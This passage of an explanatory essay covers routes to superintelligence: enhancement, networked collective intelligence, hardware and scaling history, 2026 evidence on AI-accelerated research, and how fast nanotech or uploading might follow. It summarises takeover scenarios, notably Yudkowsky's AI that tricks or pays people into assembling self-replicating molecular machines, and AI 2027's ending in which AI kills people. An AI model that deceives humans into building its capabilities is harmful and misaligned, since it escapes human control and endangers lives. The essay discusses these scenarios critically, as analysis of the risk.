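Selection could still affect science before it changed the average much. If a group's mean IQ rises from 100 to 105, the proportion above 145 nearly triples, from about 0.14% to 0.38%. But if only 3% of babies came from selected embryos, the number of people above 145 in the whole generation would rise by only about 6%, which would help research but not transform it.

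Bostrom argued for enhancement on grounds of safety as much as speed. In The Conversation, he called it perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He thought it would be better on balance for more competent people to oversee the arrival of such machines, even if those people also brought it forward. The plan works only if the enhanced people grow up before the machines arrive.

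### Networks as minds

Unlike genetic selection, better networks can work with people who are already alive. Vinge had included networks and their users among his routes to superintelligence since 1993, and by 2010 he thought people with access to the cloud were already evidence of radical intellectual change. He also saw that the machines in these networks had much more room to grow than the people, who number only a few billion.

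Vinge called Digital Gaia, his world of networked sensors and processors, a "clearcut, credible path", but his notes don't explain how a very large number of small devices would start to reason. A factory full of sensors can report its temperature and order spare parts, but a person or program still has to interpret the readings.

The global brain idea offers more of a mechanism. H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain" in the 1930s, a constantly updated encyclopedia for everyone, and Peter Russell's book *The Global Brain* popularised the current name in 1982. In the 1990s, Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen in Brussels compared web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses. The brain strengthens some connections through use, so they suggested a web that would strengthen links people followed often and add shortcuts between pages people read one after another. The network would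 learn from its users without anyone directing it.

Search engines and recommendation systems now do something similar, and they have made things far easier to find. But they mostly learn what people click on, which is often not what is true or useful. People and companies also often gain by misleading the rest of the network, unlike neurons, which don't compete with the brain they belong to.

Bostrom defines collective superintelligence most carefully, as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A group therefore has to far outperform the organisations that exist now. If it only had to outperform individuals, the world might have been superintelligent for centuries, since a large company can already design a processor that no single engineer could, and humanity as a whole knows more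 than any genius.

### Is there a general intelligence of groups?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have something similar. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and negotiating over scarce resources. One factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation in the groups' performance. It also predicted how well the groups did afterwards on a more complicated task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

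Surprisingly, this factor correlated only weakly, at about 0.15, with the average intelligence of a group's members. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions in photographs of eyes, when they took turns more equally in conversation, and when more of them were women. The researchers thought the last result was largely due to women's higher scores on the eyes test. If they were right, a group could become more intelligent without recruiting more intelligent people.

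Two papers challenged these findings in 2017. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no difference. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed existing data and argued that the evidence for a general factor was weak, partly because a few groups that hardly tried could make unrelated tasks look connected. Woolley and her colleagues disputed that reanalysis, and in 2021 they published a larger reanalysis with Christoph Riedl, covering 1,356 groups from 22 samples. It supported a general factor and found that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

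The factor is probably real, but its size and causes are uncertain, and several researchers worked on both the original result and its main defence. The dispute has limited bearing on superintelligence, because the experiments compare small groups with one another on tasks that take minutes or hours. Even if the factor distinguishes better groups from worse ones, it gives no reason to expect a group that outperforms every existing institution.

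### What connection improves, and where it stops

Connection has clearly made groups more capable over the long run. *SRG 4* suggests writing, printing, larger populations, money and markets, and better government as the main causes. The internet has added some well-documented cases:

- In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem on his blog. In about six weeks, 27 people wrote some 800 comments and had essentially solved the problem.
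- In 2011 players of Foldit, an online game about folding proteins, worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus within three weeks. It had defeated specialists for over a decade.
- In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and the company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later.

In each case, the network quickly brought a problem to people who could solve it, but it did not make them better at reasoning. Networks are very good at this kind of matching and at jobs that divide into many independent pieces, such as writing an encyclopedia.

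Coordination takes more effort when the parts of a task depend on one another. In a group of n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 45 pairs for 10 people, 4,950 for 100 and about 50 million for 10,000. The software engineer Fred Brooks used this formula in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Organisations avoid most of these conversations by having managers and departments, but a manager who summarises the work of 50 people leaves most of it out.

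Faster networks don't remove this limit, because people still have to read or hear every message at the slow rates that Zheng and Meister estimated. If 1,000 colleagues each write a report that takes an hour to read, one person would need half a working year to read them all.

More contact can also make a group's judgment worse. Averaging many people's guesses works well when their errors are independent and cancel out. In a 2011 experiment in Zurich, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see the others' answers. Among the students who saw them, answers became more alike without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident in their answers.

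Research as a whole shows that it is hard to get more out of larger groups. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, even though the later researchers had email, the web and vastly better computers. Some of the increase may reflect harder problems, but better connections clearly did not make up for it.

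A group could escape the limit on reading speed if some of its members were AI systems. One commenter on the reading-group guide argued that a team of people with steadily improving AI would have no upper limit to its intelligence. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. A team could also consist entirely of AI agents, which can read a thousand reports in minutes. Engineers can add more agents without waiting the twenty years a person takes to grow up.

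## Did artificial intelligence need any of the other steps?

AI systems can now prove new theorems and do some of the research that improves AI. Engineers built them without nanobots, scans of human brains, brain implants or genetically enhanced people.

Moravec and Kurzweil both thought AI would need computers about as powerful as a brain. Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, while Kurzweil expected much of it to come from brain scans. Kurzweil also expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to make the computers cheap. Of these steps, only very fast computers turned out to matter, and engineers got them from an unexpected source.

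### Computers as powerful as a brain

Moravec used the retina to estimate the whole brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second, and later at 10^14. Kurzweil scaled up from computer models of particular brain regions, got between 10^14 and 10^15, and used 10^16 to be cautious. The table compares the dates they gave with what manufacturers achieved, using the Top500 list of supercomputers and the speeds of gaming graphics cards at 32-bit precision.

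| Estimate | Operations per second | Supercomputer: forecast | Supercomputer: actual | Cheap computer: forecast | Cheap computer: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1988) | 10^13 | About 2010 | 2002 | About 2030 | 2017 |
| Moravec's later figure | 10^14 | None | 2005 | 2020s | 2025, for about $2,000 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 10^16 | About 2010 | 2011 | 2020 | Not yet |

The comparison is rough because an instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but Moravec's hardware dates were either about right or too late. Kurzweil was nearly right about supercomputers but far too optimistic about cheap machines. In 2020, Nvidia's RTX 3080 card cost $699 and performed about 3 × 10^13 operations per second, about 1/230 of the performance per dollar he had forecast. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, but even with four-bit numbers the card reached only about a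 fifteenth of his forecast.

The rate of improvement explains most of the gap. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, studied 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Moravec's trend implies a similar rate, a doubling every two years, but Kurzweil assumed a doubling every year. Over the fifteen years to 2020, performance per dollar would grow 33,000-fold at Kurzweil's rate but only 64-fold at the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found.

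The molecular circuits never arrived. Manufacturers did start building chips upwards, as Kurzweil expected, and the fastest AI chips now sit beside stacks of eight or more memory chips. But the layers are ordinary silicon, which factories pattern with light.

Nobody knows how much computing a brain does. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Both figures assume the right software.

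Moravec and Kurzweil mostly compared the brain with a computer running a finished mind. In practice, training was the expensive part. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which would have taken a year on a machine with Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, or more than 60 years on the same machine. No $1,000 computer could have done that in a useful time, so companies rented or bought thousands of chips and ran them together for months. AI therefore did not need cheap brain-equivalent computers, although falling prices helped a great deal.

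### What AlexNet used

The turning point came in 2012, in an annual contest for programs that recognise what is in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network now called AlexNet. Programs had five guesses to name the main object in each picture, choosing from 1,000 categories. The Toronto entry, which averaged several networks, missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

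A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit in AlexNet took a weighted sum of its inputs and passed it on if it was positive:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is a constant. AlexNet had about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable numbers. During training, the computer ran a batch of labelled pictures through the network and measured how wrong the answers were. It then worked backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusted every weight slightly to reduce the error. This procedure, backpropagation, became well known in 1986, and Yann LeCun had used it to read handwritten digits by 1989.

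So the method was more than twenty years old, but the team had more examples and faster chips than earlier researchers. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had collected millions of pictures from the internet and paid people online to label them, and the contest used 1.2 million of these for training.

The chips were two Nvidia GTX 580s, made for video games. To draw a game, a computer does the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once, and a neural network needs much the same arithmetic for its units. Nvidia had released software in 2007 that let programmers use its cards for other work. Together, the two cards could perform about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, a third of Moravec's lower estimate and a three-thousandth of Kurzweil's. They trained one network in five to six days. The paper predicted that results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs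 and bigger datasets".

Graphics chips seem to have sped up progress a great deal without being essential. In the same year, a Google team trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, so a rich company could manage without graphics chips. In 2013, researchers at Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of similar size in a few days on three machines with graphics cards. The cards put such experiments within reach of three people at a university. No list of steps to superintelligence included consumer demand for graphics cards.

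### Text and money

Language models use the same kind of training on a different task. The model reads part of a text, gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and adjusts its weights to make the actual next one more likely. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, mostly from web pages. A child takes in roughly 100 million words by the early teens, so GPT-3 read about 2,000 times as much.

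The internet is therefore the only item on the lists that clearly contributed to AI, mainly by giving programs access to text written by billions of people. Vinge and Bostrom had counted networks as a separate route to superintelligence.

Spending followed from a measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's prediction error L falls smoothly as the computing C used in training rises:

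L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing cuts the error by only about 11%, but this improvement was predictable over many orders of magnitude, and small reductions in error often came with large gains in what a model could do. Companies could therefore justify each larger model before building it. Customers now pay part of the cost. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

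Programs that reason in words came before robots that can get around the world, the reverse of the order Moravec predicted. Engineers are now using these programs to control robots.

### How much did neuroscience contribute?

The basic idea of a neural network came from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires when its inputs exceed a threshold. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the visual field, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a network he published in 1980, and LeCun's networks and AlexNet inherited it.

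In a 2017 review in *Neuron*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and three colleagues argued that neuroscience had been central to AI and would remain so. One of their examples is a program that learned to play Atari games partly by replaying stored experiences, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest. Anthony Zador and many others made a similar case in 2023, adding that animals learn from far less data than machines do and handle the physical world much better.

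The case against is that engineers kept what worked and dropped the biology. AlexNet had a feature, modelled on real neurons, in which strongly active units damped their neighbours. Two years later, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that it didn't improve their networks and used more memory and time. Francis Crick complained in 1989 that backpropagation was an unrealistic account of the brain, but it is still the standard way to train networks. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from work on machine translation at Google in 2017, and one of its main attractions was that it ran well on parallel chips. In 2020 another Google team showed that a transformer without most of the structure that earlier image networks had borrowed from the visual cortex could match the best of them if trained on enough pictures.

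Both sides can be right about different periods. Without the early work on neurons, researchers might have taken much longer to try networks of simple units. But those ideas came from microscopes and single electrodes, and the last essential one was published before Kurzweil wrote any of his books. His forecast depended on detailed scans and working models of every brain region, and AI used neither. Good also seems to have been wrong that people would first have to understand much more about the brain or about thought, since engineers still can't explain in detail how their own models reach most answers.

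### Where AI stands in December 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of new ability, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit is disputed because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

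Checking results is becoming a larger share of the work. OpenAI released many more results on October 6. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

AI research is harder to measure than mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. People still set the priorities, and agents spent very little of their effort on high-level planning.

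A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's summary, agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Better models may not explain the whole rise, since researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, while *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000. The same article reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models, which is the unevenness the OpenAI report's title refers to.

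Researchers complained to OpenAI about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that judgment, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the model uses the results to plan another, within a budget of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, and the best human attempt on each of eight tasks set the standard. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the best human attempt achieved in 40 gets a "compute multiplier" of 2.

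Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, while an expert cost $9,123. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that.

The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's final score, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models mostly reach a good answer much sooner, then improve on it more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no component that was new to the literature in the 540 solutions that models chose to submit. The human solutions had none either, so the test shows only that nobody needed to invent anything in 40 hours of chip time, not that experts are more inventive.

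The tasks also came with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance. And the models did not have to choose which problem was worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

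### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR's central estimate is that the pace rose to 1.9 times its previous level, in which case AI assistance alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times.

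The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of it because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement speeds up the following ones by enough to keep the pace of progress rising. A pace that doubles and then stays constant doesn't meet this condition, because every year brings the same two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

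### From automated research to superintelligence

Economists have a simple way to write down Good's argument. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is then

g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software means proportionally more research effort, so R rises with A and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β, but slows down if λ is smaller, even though no person is holding it back.

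In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated the ratio λ/β at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. A ratio above 1 means an explosion, so their central estimate points to one, but the range also includes values well below 1.

Recent measurements have encouraged people who expect an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without human researchers, may be less than a year away. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend, measured on eight small tasks, into the published AI Futures Model. This raised the model's forecast probability that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence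 from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that the trend holds in the largest laboratories.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose that every gain leads to a further gain a fifth as large. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 times the original gain. With a tenth instead of a fifth, it is 1.11 times. Feedback of that strength would add a useful 11–25% to the original gain before fading.

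Part of Naam's argument, published in September, was that progress showed no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment six weeks later is evidence against this. It is much weaker evidence about whether the feedback is close to self-sustaining. Naam himself points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The disagreement is mostly about what would hold automated researchers back.

**Computing power and experiments.** An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for its experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites reporting that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's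 time, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8, and instant coding would only double the overall speed.

The best reply is that a researcher with good judgment needs fewer experiments. A compute multiplier of 2.3 lets a researcher get the same result in less than half the chip time, so an AI with much better judgment would need far fewer chips. This works only if small experiments reliably predict how large models behave. Some effects appear only at full scale, and a full training run takes weeks or months no matter how skilled its designer is. More chips would help, but new chip factories take years to build.

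**Data.** Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public internet holds about 300 trillion word pieces of usable human text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. So far, developers have coped with the shortage by letting models practise on problems with answers that a program can check. A model can attempt a proof a thousand times and learn from the attempts that succeed. Nobody has an equally good check for a business strategy or a new theory of disease, which may take years to test. AI might therefore far surpass people at mathematics and programming well before it does so in nearly every field, which is what superintelligence requires.

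This unevenness also weakens Kurzweil's argument that the first human-level machines would be of little use for improving intelligence. Developers have trained AI hardest on programming and research, so it may become expert at improving AI before it can do many ordinary jobs. Kurzweil's sixteen-year gap between human-level AI and the singularity looks too long if feedback is strong, but it could be about right if feedback is as weak as Naam thinks.

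**Deliberate restraint.** Companies or governments could also choose to slow AI development. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Partial limits may achieve little. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems in August, the computing used to train and test models of that class fell by 59% over the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop.

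Forecasts from people in the field differ widely, partly because they concern different events. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). By this, Legg means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is much less demanding than superintelligence.

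Company leaders have an incentive to predict short timelines, but their recent record gives less reason to discount their forecasts than that incentive suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

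Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long stressed that computing and experiments limit progress, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Legg's 65% and Erdil's 20% are compatible, since a machine that can do what most people do might still need years of experiments, chips and data to surpass the best of them at everything.

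## If superintelligent AI comes first, how soon could the other technologies follow?

Kurzweil expected nanotechnology and brain scans to help people build strong AI. If superintelligent AI arrives before either, it could help people build nanobots, brain emulations and better implants. Bostrom described this reversed order in his 2003 essay. Estimates of how long these technologies would then take range from about a week to several decades.

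### Who expects the reversed order, and how fast?

The shortest estimate comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person and learns to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make molecules to order and ship them by courier. Then it pays someone to mix the vials, or tricks them into doing it. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions and build better machines. He thought this might take about a week, and that a machine with some 19,000 years of thinking time in that week would probably find a faster way.

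He tells nearly the same story in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the site of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. In this version, the proteins form a small factory that builds diamond-like "bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements from the air. He presents the story as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do, so a flaw in one step wouldn't refute his general claim.

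Yudkowsky was right that AI could predict protein folding without a planet-sized computer, as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did for many natural proteins in 2020. But six years later nobody has designed proteins that assemble into a programmable factory, so predicting folding was not the last obstacle. The week also leaves time for only one or two deliveries, so nearly everything would have to work the first time. *AGI Ruin* itself says that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, which rules out the trial and error that has worked well for AI in mathematics.

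In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology*, another of his essays, repeats his definition of powerful AI as, among other things, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

Amodei argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. He therefore thinks more talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He is very sceptical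 that anyone could fit a century of progress into a single year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. He also thinks uploading will probably take longer than his 5 to 10 years.

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has reason to be optimistic about it. But some critics think he is too cautious. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best people throughout the period. Amodei does expect AI to improve itself, but thinks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. That is plausible for work that is mostly waiting for experiments, but much less so for work that needs only a computer.

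AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gives the most detailed order of events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and automates most of the economy by about 2029. AI research speeds up first, then robot factories, then nearly everything else. The AIs design robots very quickly, but people still have to buy, assemble and move equipment. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the scenario, fusion power and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029.

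The AI 2027 scenario has two endings, depending on whether the leading company slows down. If it races ahead, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028, but brain scans appear only in 2030, when robots scan the people the AI has killed. In the slower ending, governments still have to settle the question of uploading.

The robot economy doubles in about a year, compared with roughly twenty years for today's economy. The argument for this is that a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully automated economy might copy itself about as fast. But a car factory doesn't make its own machine tools, chips or power stations, so its output of cars is weak evidence of how fast it could reproduce itself.

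By January 2026, Kokotajlo had pushed his dates back, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later moved towards shorter timelines again. For this question, the gaps between events matter more than the dates. One of the co-authors said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had to fill in many details that were individually unlikely.

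### What can intelligence speed up?

Suppose a project takes n rounds of work, each with some thinking time and some experiment time:

total time = n × (thinking + experiment)

If the project takes 20 rounds, each with three months of thinking and a one-month experiment, it lasts 80 months. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut this to 20 months. If it also chose better experiments and needed only half as many rounds, the project would take 10 months, which is eight times as fast even though each experiment still takes a month.

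Thinking here includes design, data analysis and simulation, all of which run on computers. AI can also reduce the number of rounds, as Opus 5.5 did when it chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Running projects in parallel helps too, and Amodei thinks many of the big discoveries in biology are independent enough for this. But more thinking can't make cells divide much faster, and some reactions take days. New equipment also takes time to build, especially if it needs a new factory.

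Clinical trials are partly an exception. Amodei argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs rises roughly with 1/(effect)², so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Covid vaccines worked very well and received approval in about nine months. AI that designed much better treatments could therefore shorten trials considerably.

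This works less well for brain implants and nanobots. A trial can quickly show that an implant lets someone speak, but not that it will still be safe in twenty years. Healthy people would presumably want that evidence before having one put in.

### How soon could brain emulation follow AGI?

Brain emulation involves most of these delays, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (Binder, 2026), a memo on LessWrong, tries to add them up. It assumes that AGI has already arrived and examines what would still take time. The memo's poster, djbinder, is a biosecurity researcher whose profile matches that of Damon Binder, who, according to MATS's *Damon Binder*, works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Binder says the ideas are the author's own, but Claude helped with the text and wrote most of the appendices, where many of the cost estimates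 come from.

AI would remove some enormous obstacles, such as the work of proofreading a map of one human brain. That would take people about 300 billion hours at three and a half hours per neuron, but software could eventually do nearly all of it. Three physical stages would remain.

| Stage | Binder's estimate | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on neurons | 3–12 months | Each batch of cells needs 1–3 months to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
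| Mouse tests | 2–4 months | Scanning at least one mouse brain, emulating it and fixing what goes wrong |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging about 1.2 million small blocks of tissue |

The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. Binder gives a very optimistic total of about six months, presumably because the stages could overlap a little, and thinks it could easily take more than twelve. These estimates all assume about $10 billion of equipment.

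The human scan depends on a microscope that doesn't exist yet. Binder estimates that scanning a human brain with the best current version of expansion microscopy would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A different type of microscope works 56 times faster but doesn't show enough detail. If engineers could combine the two, the job would shrink to 16,000 microscope-years, and a three-month scan would need 64,000 microscopes. If they couldn't, the same scan would need 3.6 million of the slower microscopes. By the memo's estimate, manufacturers make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. To have 64,000 ready in time, they would have to start building during the neuron experiments, before anyone knew exactly what the microscopes needed to detect.

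The neuron experiments are meant to find the brain's rules for learning. Binder estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many measurements the work would require. Researchers have not worked out the full rules for even one type of neuron. Money can buy more measurements at once, but each unexpected result that requires another batch adds one to three months.

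Simulation could replace some of these experiments, but a simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Binder cites a model of one chemical process in a single spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal. Simulating ten seconds took about 2,400 hours of processor-core time, and learning takes minutes to hours. A superintelligent AI might greatly reduce the cost, but somebody would still have to check the results against living cells.

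The mouse tests seem too short to reveal a slightly wrong learning rule. Binder thinks a human emulation could run at up to five times normal speed. At that speed, a year of a mouse's life would take about ten weeks to simulate, which is most of the time allowed for the stage. Even a year would be too short to test whether a human emulation would stay sane for decades.

Binder doubts that even a superintelligence could find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, since any method has to collect petabytes of detail from features about 15 nanometres across. That might be too pessimistic, as an alternative is to give every neuron its own DNA barcode and use sequencing machines to find which neurons connect. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a faster plan for uploading, considers barcoding as a possible obstacle. Binder points out that a virus would first have to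 carry the barcodes to all 86 billion neurons in a living brain. Nanobots could also change the timetable, if Yudkowsky is right about how quickly an AI could build them.

Schons, whose forecast for human emulation Binder broadly accepts, doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. This is a good reason to treat 7 to 20 months as a minimum. It also explains much of the gap between Binder and Amodei, who thinks uploading will probably take more than 5 to 10 years after powerful AI. Binder estimates how fast people could do it with maximum effort, while Amodei is guessing what will actually happen.

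There may be little reason to try that hard to develop uploading. According to Binder, one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and cost about $40,000 an hour to run. At one to five times human speed, each human-equivalent hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour from a well-paid professional. AI would do most of the same work for far less, so companies would not need uploading for cheap labour. People might still want it as a way to survive.

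### Evidence from laboratories and factories in 2026

AI has made much faster progress in software than in physical work, but there are now a few results to go on.

In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task that had usually required specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, although specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News, summarising a report in *Nature*, puts the success rate at about 11%. If each design had an independent 11% chance, 20 designs would give a 90% chance that at least one worked. That rate is very useful for a drug that only has to bind to one target. Researchers still have to make and test the proteins, but they may need only one round instead of several.

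An 11% rate is less encouraging for Yudkowsky's factory, because binding is one of the simplest things a protein can do. A molecular factory needs many different parts that bind, move and speed up reactions in coordination, and testing each part separately would not show that they worked together.

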